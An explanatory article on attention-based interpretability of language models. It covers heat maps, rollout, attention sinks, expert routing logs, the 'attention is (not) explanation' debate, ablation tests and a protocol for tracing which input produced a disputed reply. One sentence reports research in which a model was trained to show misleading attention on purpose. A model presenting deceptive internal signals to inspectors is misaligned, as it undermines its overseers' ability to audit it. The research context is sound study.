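An engineer at the shop wants to know which words the language model drew on when it generated a reply promising Thursday. The stored conversation doesn't include attention maps, so she reruns the model on the text to get them. The result is a table indexed by layer, head, query position and key position. Fixing the first three gives her one row of attention weights that add up to 1. A heat map stacks these rows and shows the weights as colours.

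The query position is easy to get wrong by one. A model that writes from left to right generates each token at the position before it. If the reply reads "by Thursday", the row for "by" shows the attention used to generate "Thursday". The row for "Thursday" helped generate the next token.

The layer and head are harder to choose because there are so many. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 1,024 heads and the largest has 16,128 (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). With a thousand rows to browse, the engineer will probably find one that peaks on the date in the memory record, whether or not that head had anything to do with the answer. A single head is worth showing if she picked it beforehand based on experiments on other texts that established what it does. Otherwise she should at least say how many heads she looked at.

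A reader can also combine heads, usually by averaging all the heads in a layer. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention on "parcel" and 0.1 on "Thursday", and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each word, a pattern that neither head has. Averaging also counts every head equally, although some add much more to the layer's output than others.

### Deeper layers, rollout and flow

A heat map labels each position with its input word, but the labels are accurate only for the first layer. After that layer, the vector at the position labeled "Thursday", for example, also contains information from other positions. By layer 20, it may have little to do with that word.

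In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small six-layer network to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the network should rely on "key". Above the third layer, however, the attention weights in their examples were almost uniform and did not favor that word.

They proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both start from the fact that a layer adds its result to the vector already at each position, so much of the old content stays where it was. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by giving half of the weight to the position itself:

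A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Here W is the layer's attention map, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attention rollout then multiplies the adjusted tables of all the layers together. Take two layers and the three tokens "parcel", "Thursday" and "by":

| Row | Raw weights (parcel, Thursday, by) | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "parcel" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
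| Layer 1, "Thursday" | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, "by" | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, "by" | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

The rollout for "by" mixes the three adjusted rows of layer 1 in the proportions 0, 0.4 and 0.6:

- parcel: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22
- Thursday: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36
- by: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The raw map of layer 2 gives "parcel" a weight of zero. Rollout gives it 22%, because the position of "Thursday" already contained some information from "parcel" after layer 1.

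Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and the method finds the most that could flow between "by" in the top layer and each input word. In the example, that maximum is 0.5 for "parcel", 0.6 for "Thursday" and 0.6 for "by". These numbers don't add up to 1, because the method computes each one separately, and they distinguish less sharply between the words. Flow is also slow, because its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. A text twice as long takes sixteen times the computation.

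To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema blanked out each input word in turn and measured how much the network's prediction changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
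| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow clearly improve on raw weights in the deeper layers, but this result comes from a tiny network on a task with an obvious right answer. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the scores with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, on a model that classified the sentiment of sentences. In the last layer the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the methods was much use there. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema never compared either method with judgements of relevance made independently of the network.

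Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out what the value vectors contain and what the feed-forward layers do. For this reason, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the multiplied attention tables encode, not for how the network's vectors change.

Abnar and Zuidema's network could attend in both directions, but in a left-to-right language model every position can attend to the first token and few can attend to the last. Attention rollout and attention flow are therefore both biased toward the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying either method to such a model.

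### Weights and contributions

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Suppose a head gives three tokens these weights:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The token with the most attention contributes the least, a tenth as much as the second token. A heat map of the attention weights would make it look like the largest contributor.

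Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this multiplication into a method called norm-based analysis. They multiply the attention weight by the value vector, after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and measure the length of the result. Earlier researchers had found that in BERT, an early language model that reads in both directions, separator tokens received very large weights even though they only mark where a passage ends. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed value vectors for these tokens were short, so the separators contributed little. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

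So the correction matters most for special tokens and punctuation. Across all the vectors, length typically varied by about 22% of the average, which would rarely reverse the ranking of weights of 0.6 and 0.1. The variation can still matter when two weights are close, and common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. In a test with an outside standard, using a German-to-English translation system, the lengths also matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

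A contribution's length doesn't show its direction, though. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use a long contribution at all. Researchers still dispute whether attention in any form can explain an output.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, the most noticeable feature of an attention map is a bright column at the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues trace the observation to 2019, when researchers called the pattern "null attention" or a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. The name "attention sink" came later, from work on models that attend only to a sliding window of recent text. These models performed well only if they also kept the sink tokens.

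A sink lets a head contribute almost nothing. Softmax forces the head's weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. One head in Google's Gemma 7B model puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and on the start marker otherwise. In the example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short keys and values for the first token. These keys still attract weight because of their direction.

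*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the attention sink is usually the first token. Every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. In deep layers, it is therefore the only position with no information from other tokens mixed in.

Barbero and colleagues offer an explanation for why large models need heads that do nothing. Every layer mixes information between positions, and after enough layers all the vectors would become alike if sinks did not slow the mixing. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the start marker. They also expected larger models to have more sinks. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 46% of heads put at least 0.8 of their weight on the first token on average, compared with 78% in the largest.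 Their better evidence comes from small models that they trained on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks hardly appeared at 128 tokens and became common with longer contexts.

Work since 2025 has shown that models don't need to place much attention on the first token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each attention head. The network computes a set of numbers between 0 and 1 from the current position and multiplies the head's output by them, so the gate can switch the head off directly. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better.

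The same experiments weakened an older theory that sinks depend on "massive activations", a few very large numbers in the vectors of certain tokens. Placing the gate on the value vectors instead removed most of those numbers, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), gates that responded to the current content eliminated sinks but fixed gates did not, which fits the idea that a sink is a makeshift gate.

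A map without a sink looks cleaner, but it can be more misleading. In a gated model, a head may put 0.9 of its weight on "Thursday" while its gate is near zero. The map would then show a strong link even though the gate lets through very little of the head's output. Readers therefore need the gate values as well as the map. In Qiu and colleagues' best version, the gates averaged only 0.116. Other designs give each head an extra learned sink that corresponds to no word. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the learned sink doesn't always absorb all the spare attention, and in DeepSeek-V4 the first token can still receive a lot.

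In models with attention sinks, people often delete the first column and rescale the rest to make the map readable. Suppose a head puts 0.90 on the start marker, 0.06 on "Thursday" and 0.04 on everything else. After rescaling, "Thursday" has 0.60, and an almost idle head appears to attend mainly to the date. The caption should state the share of attention that the inspector removed.

Rollout makes the distortion worse. If every layer's average map puts 0.8 on the first token, the adjusted tables move 40% of the remaining weight to it at each layer, and that weight stays there. After ten layers, only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, is left for all the other words.

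Not every bright column is a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* suggests identifying sinks by a high weight together with a short value vector, since a punctuation mark with a high weight may be collecting information from the words before it. *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of this research, mentions a recent argument that the sink at the first token carries information about the whole text and affects what the model writes. If so, it would be wrong to delete that column without checking.

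### Routing records

In a mixture-of-experts model, the counterpart of an attention map is the router's log. The log is much smaller than a set of attention maps, and it may seem easier to read because the word "expert" suggests that each expert specializes in a subject.

The router gets its scores by multiplying the vector at a position by one learned matrix. As Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, this means that positions with similar vectors must get similar experts, though positions with quite different vectors may also get the same ones. A log entry therefore shows only that the vector lay in a certain broad region. To know what that region means, an inspector would still have to understand the network's internal vectors, which she hoped the log would let her avoid.

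The measurements suggest that a routing log is a poor guide to a text's subject. When different models answered the same question, their experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. The routing of a prompt did not predict the routing of the answer, so the engineer should keep the two parts of the log separate. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts could use nearly the same experts, yet the experts that stayed idle during the prompt still mattered once the model began to write.

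A word's context also affects which experts process it. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" in an everyday sentence and "apple" in computer code went to many of the same experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that 86% of the experts used for identical tokens differed depending on context. It takes the more hopeful view that single experts have clear meanings and that changing them steers the output. But the experts it studied are extremely small and simple, so the result may not carry over to the large experts in commercial models.

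Herbst and colleagues found encouraging evidence in ordinary models. They tested how well the activity of a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in networks without experts, and the advantage grew as the router chose a smaller fraction of the experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) nevertheless concludes that experts serve many unrelated purposes. It points out that when studies find, say, an expert for one language, they show that the expert helps process that language, but not that it does nothing else. The two findings are compatible because an expert contains many neurons, and each neuron could serve one purpose while the expert as a whole serves many.

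*RouterInterp* also notes that combinations of experts may carry meaning. A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, so most will never occur twice in a shop's logs.

A routing log records which expert ran but not the vector that went in or the one that came out, so an inspector can't tell from it what the expert computed. At a minimum, she should rerun the text and multiply the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector, as with attention. That would give the size of the expert's contribution, but not its meaning.

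Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers gave less decisive scores to text whose words had been shuffled or reversed. A drop in decisiveness might therefore flag unusual input, though they tested only 16 passages. They also cite security research which found that routing patterns can reveal what a user asked, so operators should protect routing logs as they would the conversations themselves.

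### A head with a tested function

An engineer can trust an attention map more if experiments have already shown what the head does. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments for questions whose answer appears word for word in a document given to the model. The shop's assistant does a similar task when it copies a date from a record.

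Researchers took 1,000 factual questions from an existing collection, had a language model write a document for each, and then replaced the true answer in that document. A document might place Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so a model that answered "New York" must have used the document and not its memory. The researchers then used activation patching to search for the circuit, the set of parts that produces the answer. They copied in internal values from a run on a corrupted text and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, about ten attention heads accounted for nearly the whole effect. When the models answered from memory, the circuit was different and needed more than 30 heads.

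To check the circuit, they disabled it on questions from other collections. On NQ-Swap, where the documents also contain substituted answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.12. Disabling randomly chosen parts did less damage.

Basu and colleagues looked at the attention maps only after this. A few heads in the circuit concentrated their weight on the answer's place in the document, and they chose one such head per model. For each word of the answer, their method, AttnAttrib, finds the passage to which that head gives the most weight, then presents the top passages as the source. The head also puts some weight on the first token, which the method ignores because it looks only at the document. The method needs no extra run of the model. On several collections of questions, it found the source more accurately than the alternatives, which included asking the model for its source and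 searching for the most similar sentence. For longer answers, deleting the passages it picked changed the probability of the original answer more than deleting those picked by other methods.

Accuracy fell when an answer depended on several passages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama-3-8B scored 0.59 on questions that needed one step and 0.43 on those that needed five. For comparison questions answered only with yes or no, the score was 0.14, and it rose to 0.48 when the model also had to give supporting words. One would expect this from a head that helps copy text, since "yes" is not copied from anywhere. The method also requires access to the network's weights, so an organization that rents its model couldn't use it.

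A more serious limit for an investigation is that the head kept attending to the answer's place in the document even when the model had answered from memory. Its attention therefore shows where an answer could have come from, but not necessarily where it did. In the parcel case, the head would probably attend to "Thursday" in the memory record, and might do so even if the writer had produced the day without using the record. The engineer could test this by changing the record to Friday and checking whether the reply changes too.

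## How to test whether attention explains an output

Suppose the word "Thursday" appears twice in the text the writer receives, once in the memory record and once in a note about the customer's previous order. One first-layer head gives the record's copy a weight of 0.6 and the note's copy a weight of 0.1. In the first layer of many current models, both copies have the same value vector, because these models apply position only to the queries and keys. The head therefore adds 0.7 times that vector to its output, and would add the same amount if the weights were reversed. The engineer would trace the date to a different source in each heat map, even though the rest of the network would receive identical numbers.

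Different attention weights can produce the same output even when the value vectors differ. Suppose a simple classifier scores a film review by averaging one number per word, weighted by attention. The numbers are −3 for "waste", −1 for "was" and +1 for "watched". Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a score of −1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The first attention map points to "waste" as the reason for the bad score, while the second points to "was". Longer texts leave more freedom. A review of 179 words has 179 weights, which only have to add up to 1 and give the same score.

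This shows that a map can be misleading. Finding out how often real maps are misleading takes experiments, which researchers began to run in earnest in 2019.

### The first experiments

If attention explained a prediction, words with high attention weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*.

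The main network was a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a vector for each word. A single attention layer then combined these vectors into one, which the network used to make its prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes, answering questions about CNN articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

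To compare attention with other measures, they calculated the gradient for each word (how sensitive the prediction is to a tiny change in it) and deleted each word in turn. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs and disagree on 30%. The ranges below cover the different classes within a task.

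| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
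| Whether a sentence follows | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Gradients and deletion are also imperfect measures, but they agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The simpler network in the last column processes each word separately. Its better figures suggest that the BiLSTM's are weak because the vector at each position already contains information from other words, as in the deeper layers of a transformer.

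Jain and Wallace also tested whether changing the attention weights changes the output. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network's attention was on "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They reported that they could very often find such alternatives, and warned against using attention to pick out the words "responsible" for an output.

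*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the tests on medical texts and again found only a modest correlation between attention weights and gradients for BiLSTMs.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith erased attention weights by setting them to zero. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), the size of a weight helped predict the effect of erasing it, but gradients predicted that effect better. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* gives a harsher account, in which removing highly attended items often did little and removing items with low attention sometimes did great damage. On both accounts, an inspector who wants to know which items matter has a better tool than the heat map.

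### The reply, and what it left standing

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results. Their quarrel was with the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that one part of a network computes the attention weights, and that training adjusts this part together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this part and searched for new weights separately for each text. Their search showed that other weights could produce the same prediction, but not that any trained network would produce those weights. They also hadn't measured how much attention varies between ordinary networks trained for the same task. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

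They noted that attention weights can be changed most freely without affecting the output in tasks with two classes, where the model reduces the whole text to one number. Even in Jain and Wallace's own results, randomly shuffling the weights had changed the outputs much more for the questions on CNN articles.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to give every word the same weight, retrain the network, and see whether it does any worse. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases:

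| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last two tasks the network hardly needs attention, so it's no surprise that changing the weights there does little. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had also found their lowest correlations on the sports posts. This objection doesn't apply to the other tasks, though. Attention clearly helped on the diabetes task, and its correlation with gradients was still below 0.5.

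Another of their tests measures how much attention maps ordinarily vary. They trained eight networks that differed only in their random seeds and compared the maps. The maps were much alike for sentences from film reviews but differed a lot for patients without diabetes, so an alternative map found by deliberate search is less impressive for those patients.

They also tested whether the weights were useful to a different network. They took a simple network that sees each word on its own, fixed its attention weights in advance, and trained the rest. They borrowed one set of weights from the original BiLSTM and another from an "adversary", a BiLSTM they had trained to make the same predictions with different attention:

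| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better on every task with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights do contain information about which words matter. It did badly on three tasks with the adversary's weights, which suggests that they were a worse account of the text than the BiLSTM's. On anaemia, however, it did as well with the adversary's weights as with the BiLSTM's.

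Training the adversary was itself the fourth test. A single network had to match the original predictions with different attention on all texts, so it couldn't tailor its attention weights to each text as Jain and Wallace's search had. Such adversaries existed for the two-class tasks, but their attention maps differed less from the originals than those the search had found. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different attention on those tasks.

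Wiegreffe and Pinter make a good case that "Attention is not Explanation" did not settle the matter, but their evidence supports a weaker claim than faithfulness. A list of relevant words could help a second network even if the first network had hardly relied on that list for the prediction in question. Whether one of several possible explanations is enough depends on the claim. An engineer looking for things to check can use any of several possible maps, but if she wants to report that the date came from the record and not from the note, she has to rule out the note as the source.

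Someone could also train a model to show misleading attention on purpose, as Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated in 2020.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes the literature on this dispute as vast and criticizes the research areas involved for not communicating enough. Part of the difficulty is that the original experiments used one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, while a current language model has attention in every layer and hundreds or thousands of heads.

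### Removing whole heads

Researchers can also ablate whole heads in a transformer, as Michel and colleagues did in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) by setting a head's output to zero. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, they tested the 144 heads of BERT and found that most contributed very little. The heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important, and removing some conspicuous heads had almost no effect.

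To learn which attention heads mattered, Voita and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), gave each head a switch and trained the network with a penalty for using more heads. This takes much less computation than testing heads one by one. Specialised heads contributed most to the network's performance, and removing most of the others had little effect.

Before studying a head's attention weights, it helps to remove the head and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, even a striking pattern in the head's map shows at best something the model could do without. The head may still contribute to the output, though, because removing one of two heads that do the same job has little effect.

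The method used to remove an attention head also affects the result. Setting the head's output to zero may give later layers values they never received in training, which could itself cause the damage. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces this risk. An engineer should try both methods and be suspicious of a head that matters under only one of them.

Removing a head also doesn't test its individual attention weights. A head could be essential because it always adds roughly the same vector, whatever it attends to. To test the weights, the engineer has to leave the head in place and change where it attends.

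### Moving attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied whether function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help small language models use earlier text. If these words help by attracting attention, giving them more attention should help. Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount, up to 2, to the attention score of every function word in every head and layer before the softmax step. At the highest setting, average attention at those positions rose by 16–24%.

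The effects on the models' performance were small and inconsistent. Positive numbers in the table are improvements, in percentage points:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant effect, at best +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant effect |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at a distance of 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to −5.03 |

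They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than driving it. In their view, function words contribute through the contents of their vectors. Another of their experiments fits this view. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries reduced GPT-2's probability for a later word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 0.029 for inserting random words. But the random words were also inserted at random positions, so position may explain some of the difference.

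The null results deserve less confidence than the conclusion suggests. Two of the four models had only two seeds, and Dangal and Shakya call the harm to the larger LLaMA preliminary. They checked that attention had moved only at a distance of 5 tokens. At distances of 40 to 90, where the null results matter most, attention sinks may have absorbed the change. The shift was also small in absolute terms, so a model could depend heavily on attention and still react little to it. In OPT-1.3B, average attention at these positions rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, less than a fifth of a percentage point.

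Dangal and Shakya measured how quickly average attention falls with distance, then tested how well models could retrieve a name from earlier in the text. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention falls faster in the LLaMA model, so its lower score seems to be what one would expect from the attention measurements, though Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. A better argument for their view is that both models improved as the distance grew and attention fell, though the experiment also changed the spacing between the facts.

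The same study also found a measurement artefact. Attention fell steeply up to a distance of about 40 or 50 tokens and then levelled off, but it jumped at exactly 100 tokens, where in LLaMA-3.2-1B it was 3.7 times as high as at 5 tokens. Dangal and Shakya had chosen positions in a way that meant a distance of 100 could land on the first token of the text, which is an attention sink. They reported the jump, explained it and left that distance out of the analysis. Someone who had measured only at 50 and 100 tokens might have concluded that the model remembers distant text especially well.

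### Learning which heads to trust

All these results concern raw weights or simple averages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked whether attention becomes more useful if one first finds out which heads are reliable. Their method, AT2, counts a passage as influencing an answer if removing the passage makes that answer less likely. An inspector can measure this directly by repeatedly removing random passages, but she has to start again for every answer. AT2 instead learns to predict the effect of these removals from attention.

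Each head h gets one coefficient θₕ, and the score of a passage s is

score(s) = Σ θₕAₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the passage, added up over the passage's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. Take two heads and two passages in the parcel case:

| | Coefficient | Attention to the memory record | Attention to the carrier's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
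| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Plain average | | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| AT2 score | | 0.545 | 0.08 |

The plain average ranks the carrier's page slightly higher. AT2 ranks the memory record clearly higher, because earlier ablations showed that head 1's attention predicts influence and head 2's doesn't.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, for a total of 64,000 runs of the model. In each ablation, each token had a one-half chance of being left out. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the predicted effects of the ablations correlate as closely as possible with the actual effects.

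The tests of AT2 used new answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model, with 400 examples from each of several text datasets. One test removed the five highest-scoring passages or tokens and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat both gradients and plain averaging of attention, and it performed about as well as running many ablations on each answer. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did quite poorly. When a model answered a question about a footballer's shortest field goal, for example, AT2 and the ablations both highlighted words related to the answer, while averaging gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

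Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single run of the model, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights because FlashAttention had not stored them. Ablation needed at least 32 runs per answer for similar quality. At that rate, the 64,000 runs used to train AT2 would cover ablations for about 2,000 answers, so an engineer with one disputed conversation would do better to run the ablations.

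Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a company could train them once per model. They don't carry over to another model, because they are specific to particular attention heads.

When used to investigate a failure, AT2 can miss cases where two passages matter only in combination, because it adds up their effects separately. Attention also affects the probabilities of all the words the model could produce, not only the one it picks. If "Thursday" has a probability of 0.5 and "Friday" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both days, and AT2 may attribute the reply "Thursday" to a passage that supported Friday.

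AT2's success shows that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of ablation, but an inspector can extract that information only after running ablations on the same model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ablations both to train AT2 and to evaluate it, so the method can be no better a measure of influence than ablation is.

### How the tests themselves mislead

Ablating a word, by deleting it or replacing it with a blank, gives the model a text unlike any in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the output may then reflect the model's response to damaged text rather than the word's contribution.

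One definition of faithfulness has two conditions. "Agreement" means that the explanation predicts in advance, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input. "Validity" means that the changed input is of a kind the model was trained on. A method can meet the agreement condition on unusual inputs and still provide little information about ordinary ones.

Their remedy is to train a model from the start on texts with missing words, so that a blank is a familiar input. They work for Guide Labs, which built such a model, so they have an interest in the claim that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable. Still, the two conditions are useful with any model. For instance, changing the date in the parcel record to Friday leaves the text natural, and the engineer can predict exactly how the reply should change if the writer used the record.

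Even a well-chosen change doesn't help if the scoring is unfair. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a popular test in which every word has a chance of staying in the text equal to its importance score. If the explanation is good, the words that stay should be enough to keep the output close to the original. Using film reviews and a Llama model, they obtained these results:

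| Source of the scores | Test result (higher is better) | Words kept on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients, a gradient method | 0.089 | 18 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value zeroing, an ablation method | 0.032 | 8 |

Random numbers did better than every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, which scored 0.138 and kept 62 words. The random numbers did well because they were larger on average, which kept more of the text, and the test favored high scores over accurate ones.

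Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose four words have scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which would keep about 24% of the words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which raises the share to 37.5% without changing how the words rank. They then repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%.

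With the correction, attention from the last layer did better than random numbers at finding words that are enough to preserve the output. Averaged over five collections of texts, attention scored 0.493 against 0.427 for random numbers in one model, and 0.461 against 0.365 in another. The second test removes the supposedly important words and checks for a large change in the output. Attention was about level with random numbers on this test, at 0.768 against 0.779 in the first model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the second. Huang and Chan's own method came first on the second test but slightly behind attention on the first. In general, the explanations they compared beat random numbers only when more than about half of the words were kept in the first test or removed in the second.

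So the same attention scores can pass one reasonable test and fail another. It would be easy to publish only the favourable one.

The experimenter also chooses whether to let the model recompute its attention after the change. If the model does, the measured effect includes the attention that shifts to other words, whereas freezing the original attention weights limits the effect to the loss of the word's content. Jain and Wallace froze the weights when they calculated gradients, but deleting a word lets the weights change. Two studies can therefore disagree about the same word without either making a mistake.

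### A protocol for one disputed output

The engineer should begin by writing down exactly what she wants to claim, because each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model used this passage | Change the passage and see whether the answer changes to match |
| This head mattered | Replace the head's output with zero, then with its average |
| Where this head attended mattered | Keep the head, but make its weights equal or shuffle them |
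| The map ranks the passages correctly | Remove passages in the map's order and compare with a random order |

A company that rents its model can run the first of these tests using only the text, and the last if someone gives it the attention map. The other two require the network's weights.

She should write down the expected result before running the test. In the parcel case, she might claim that the writer took "Thursday" from the memory record, and that one head shows this. If the claim is right, changing the record to Friday should put "Friday" in the reply, and spreading the head's attention evenly should make "Thursday" less likely.

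Each result then needs something to compare it with. Suppose she gets these figures:

| Change | Probability of "Thursday" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Date in the record changed to Friday | 0.04 |
| Another detail in the record changed | 0.89 |
| The head's weights made equal | 0.88 |
| The head's weights shuffled, 20 times | 0.86–0.90 |

The record clearly mattered, and the change to another detail shows that the effect came from the date, not from editing the record in itself. But the answer hardly depended on where this head attended, so the engineer can't offer its map as the explanation, even though it highlighted the right place. Another head may do the same job, and she would have to change both to test that.

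Shuffled weights, randomly removed passages and sampled replies vary from run to run, so an investigator should repeat each test several times and report the range. She doesn't need to train new copies of the network to explain what this one did, but she does if she wants to claim that models of this kind generally work this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's diabetes results show how much attention maps can differ between copies.

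A researcher who tests many attention heads also needs stronger evidence for each one. If she tests all 1,024 heads of a small Llama model at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 will seem to matter even if none does.

A researcher who runs this test should also report what did not work, including the heads she tried and dropped, the positions she left out and why, and the tests that gave a different answer. If she checked the map on 200 similar conversations and it pointed to the wrong passage in 30, she should say so in the caption of the heat map.

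## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

The tests in the last section apply to one output of one model. When several agents work on a task in turn, an engineer first has to find which output to test. A run can have more than a hundred steps, and a failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it.

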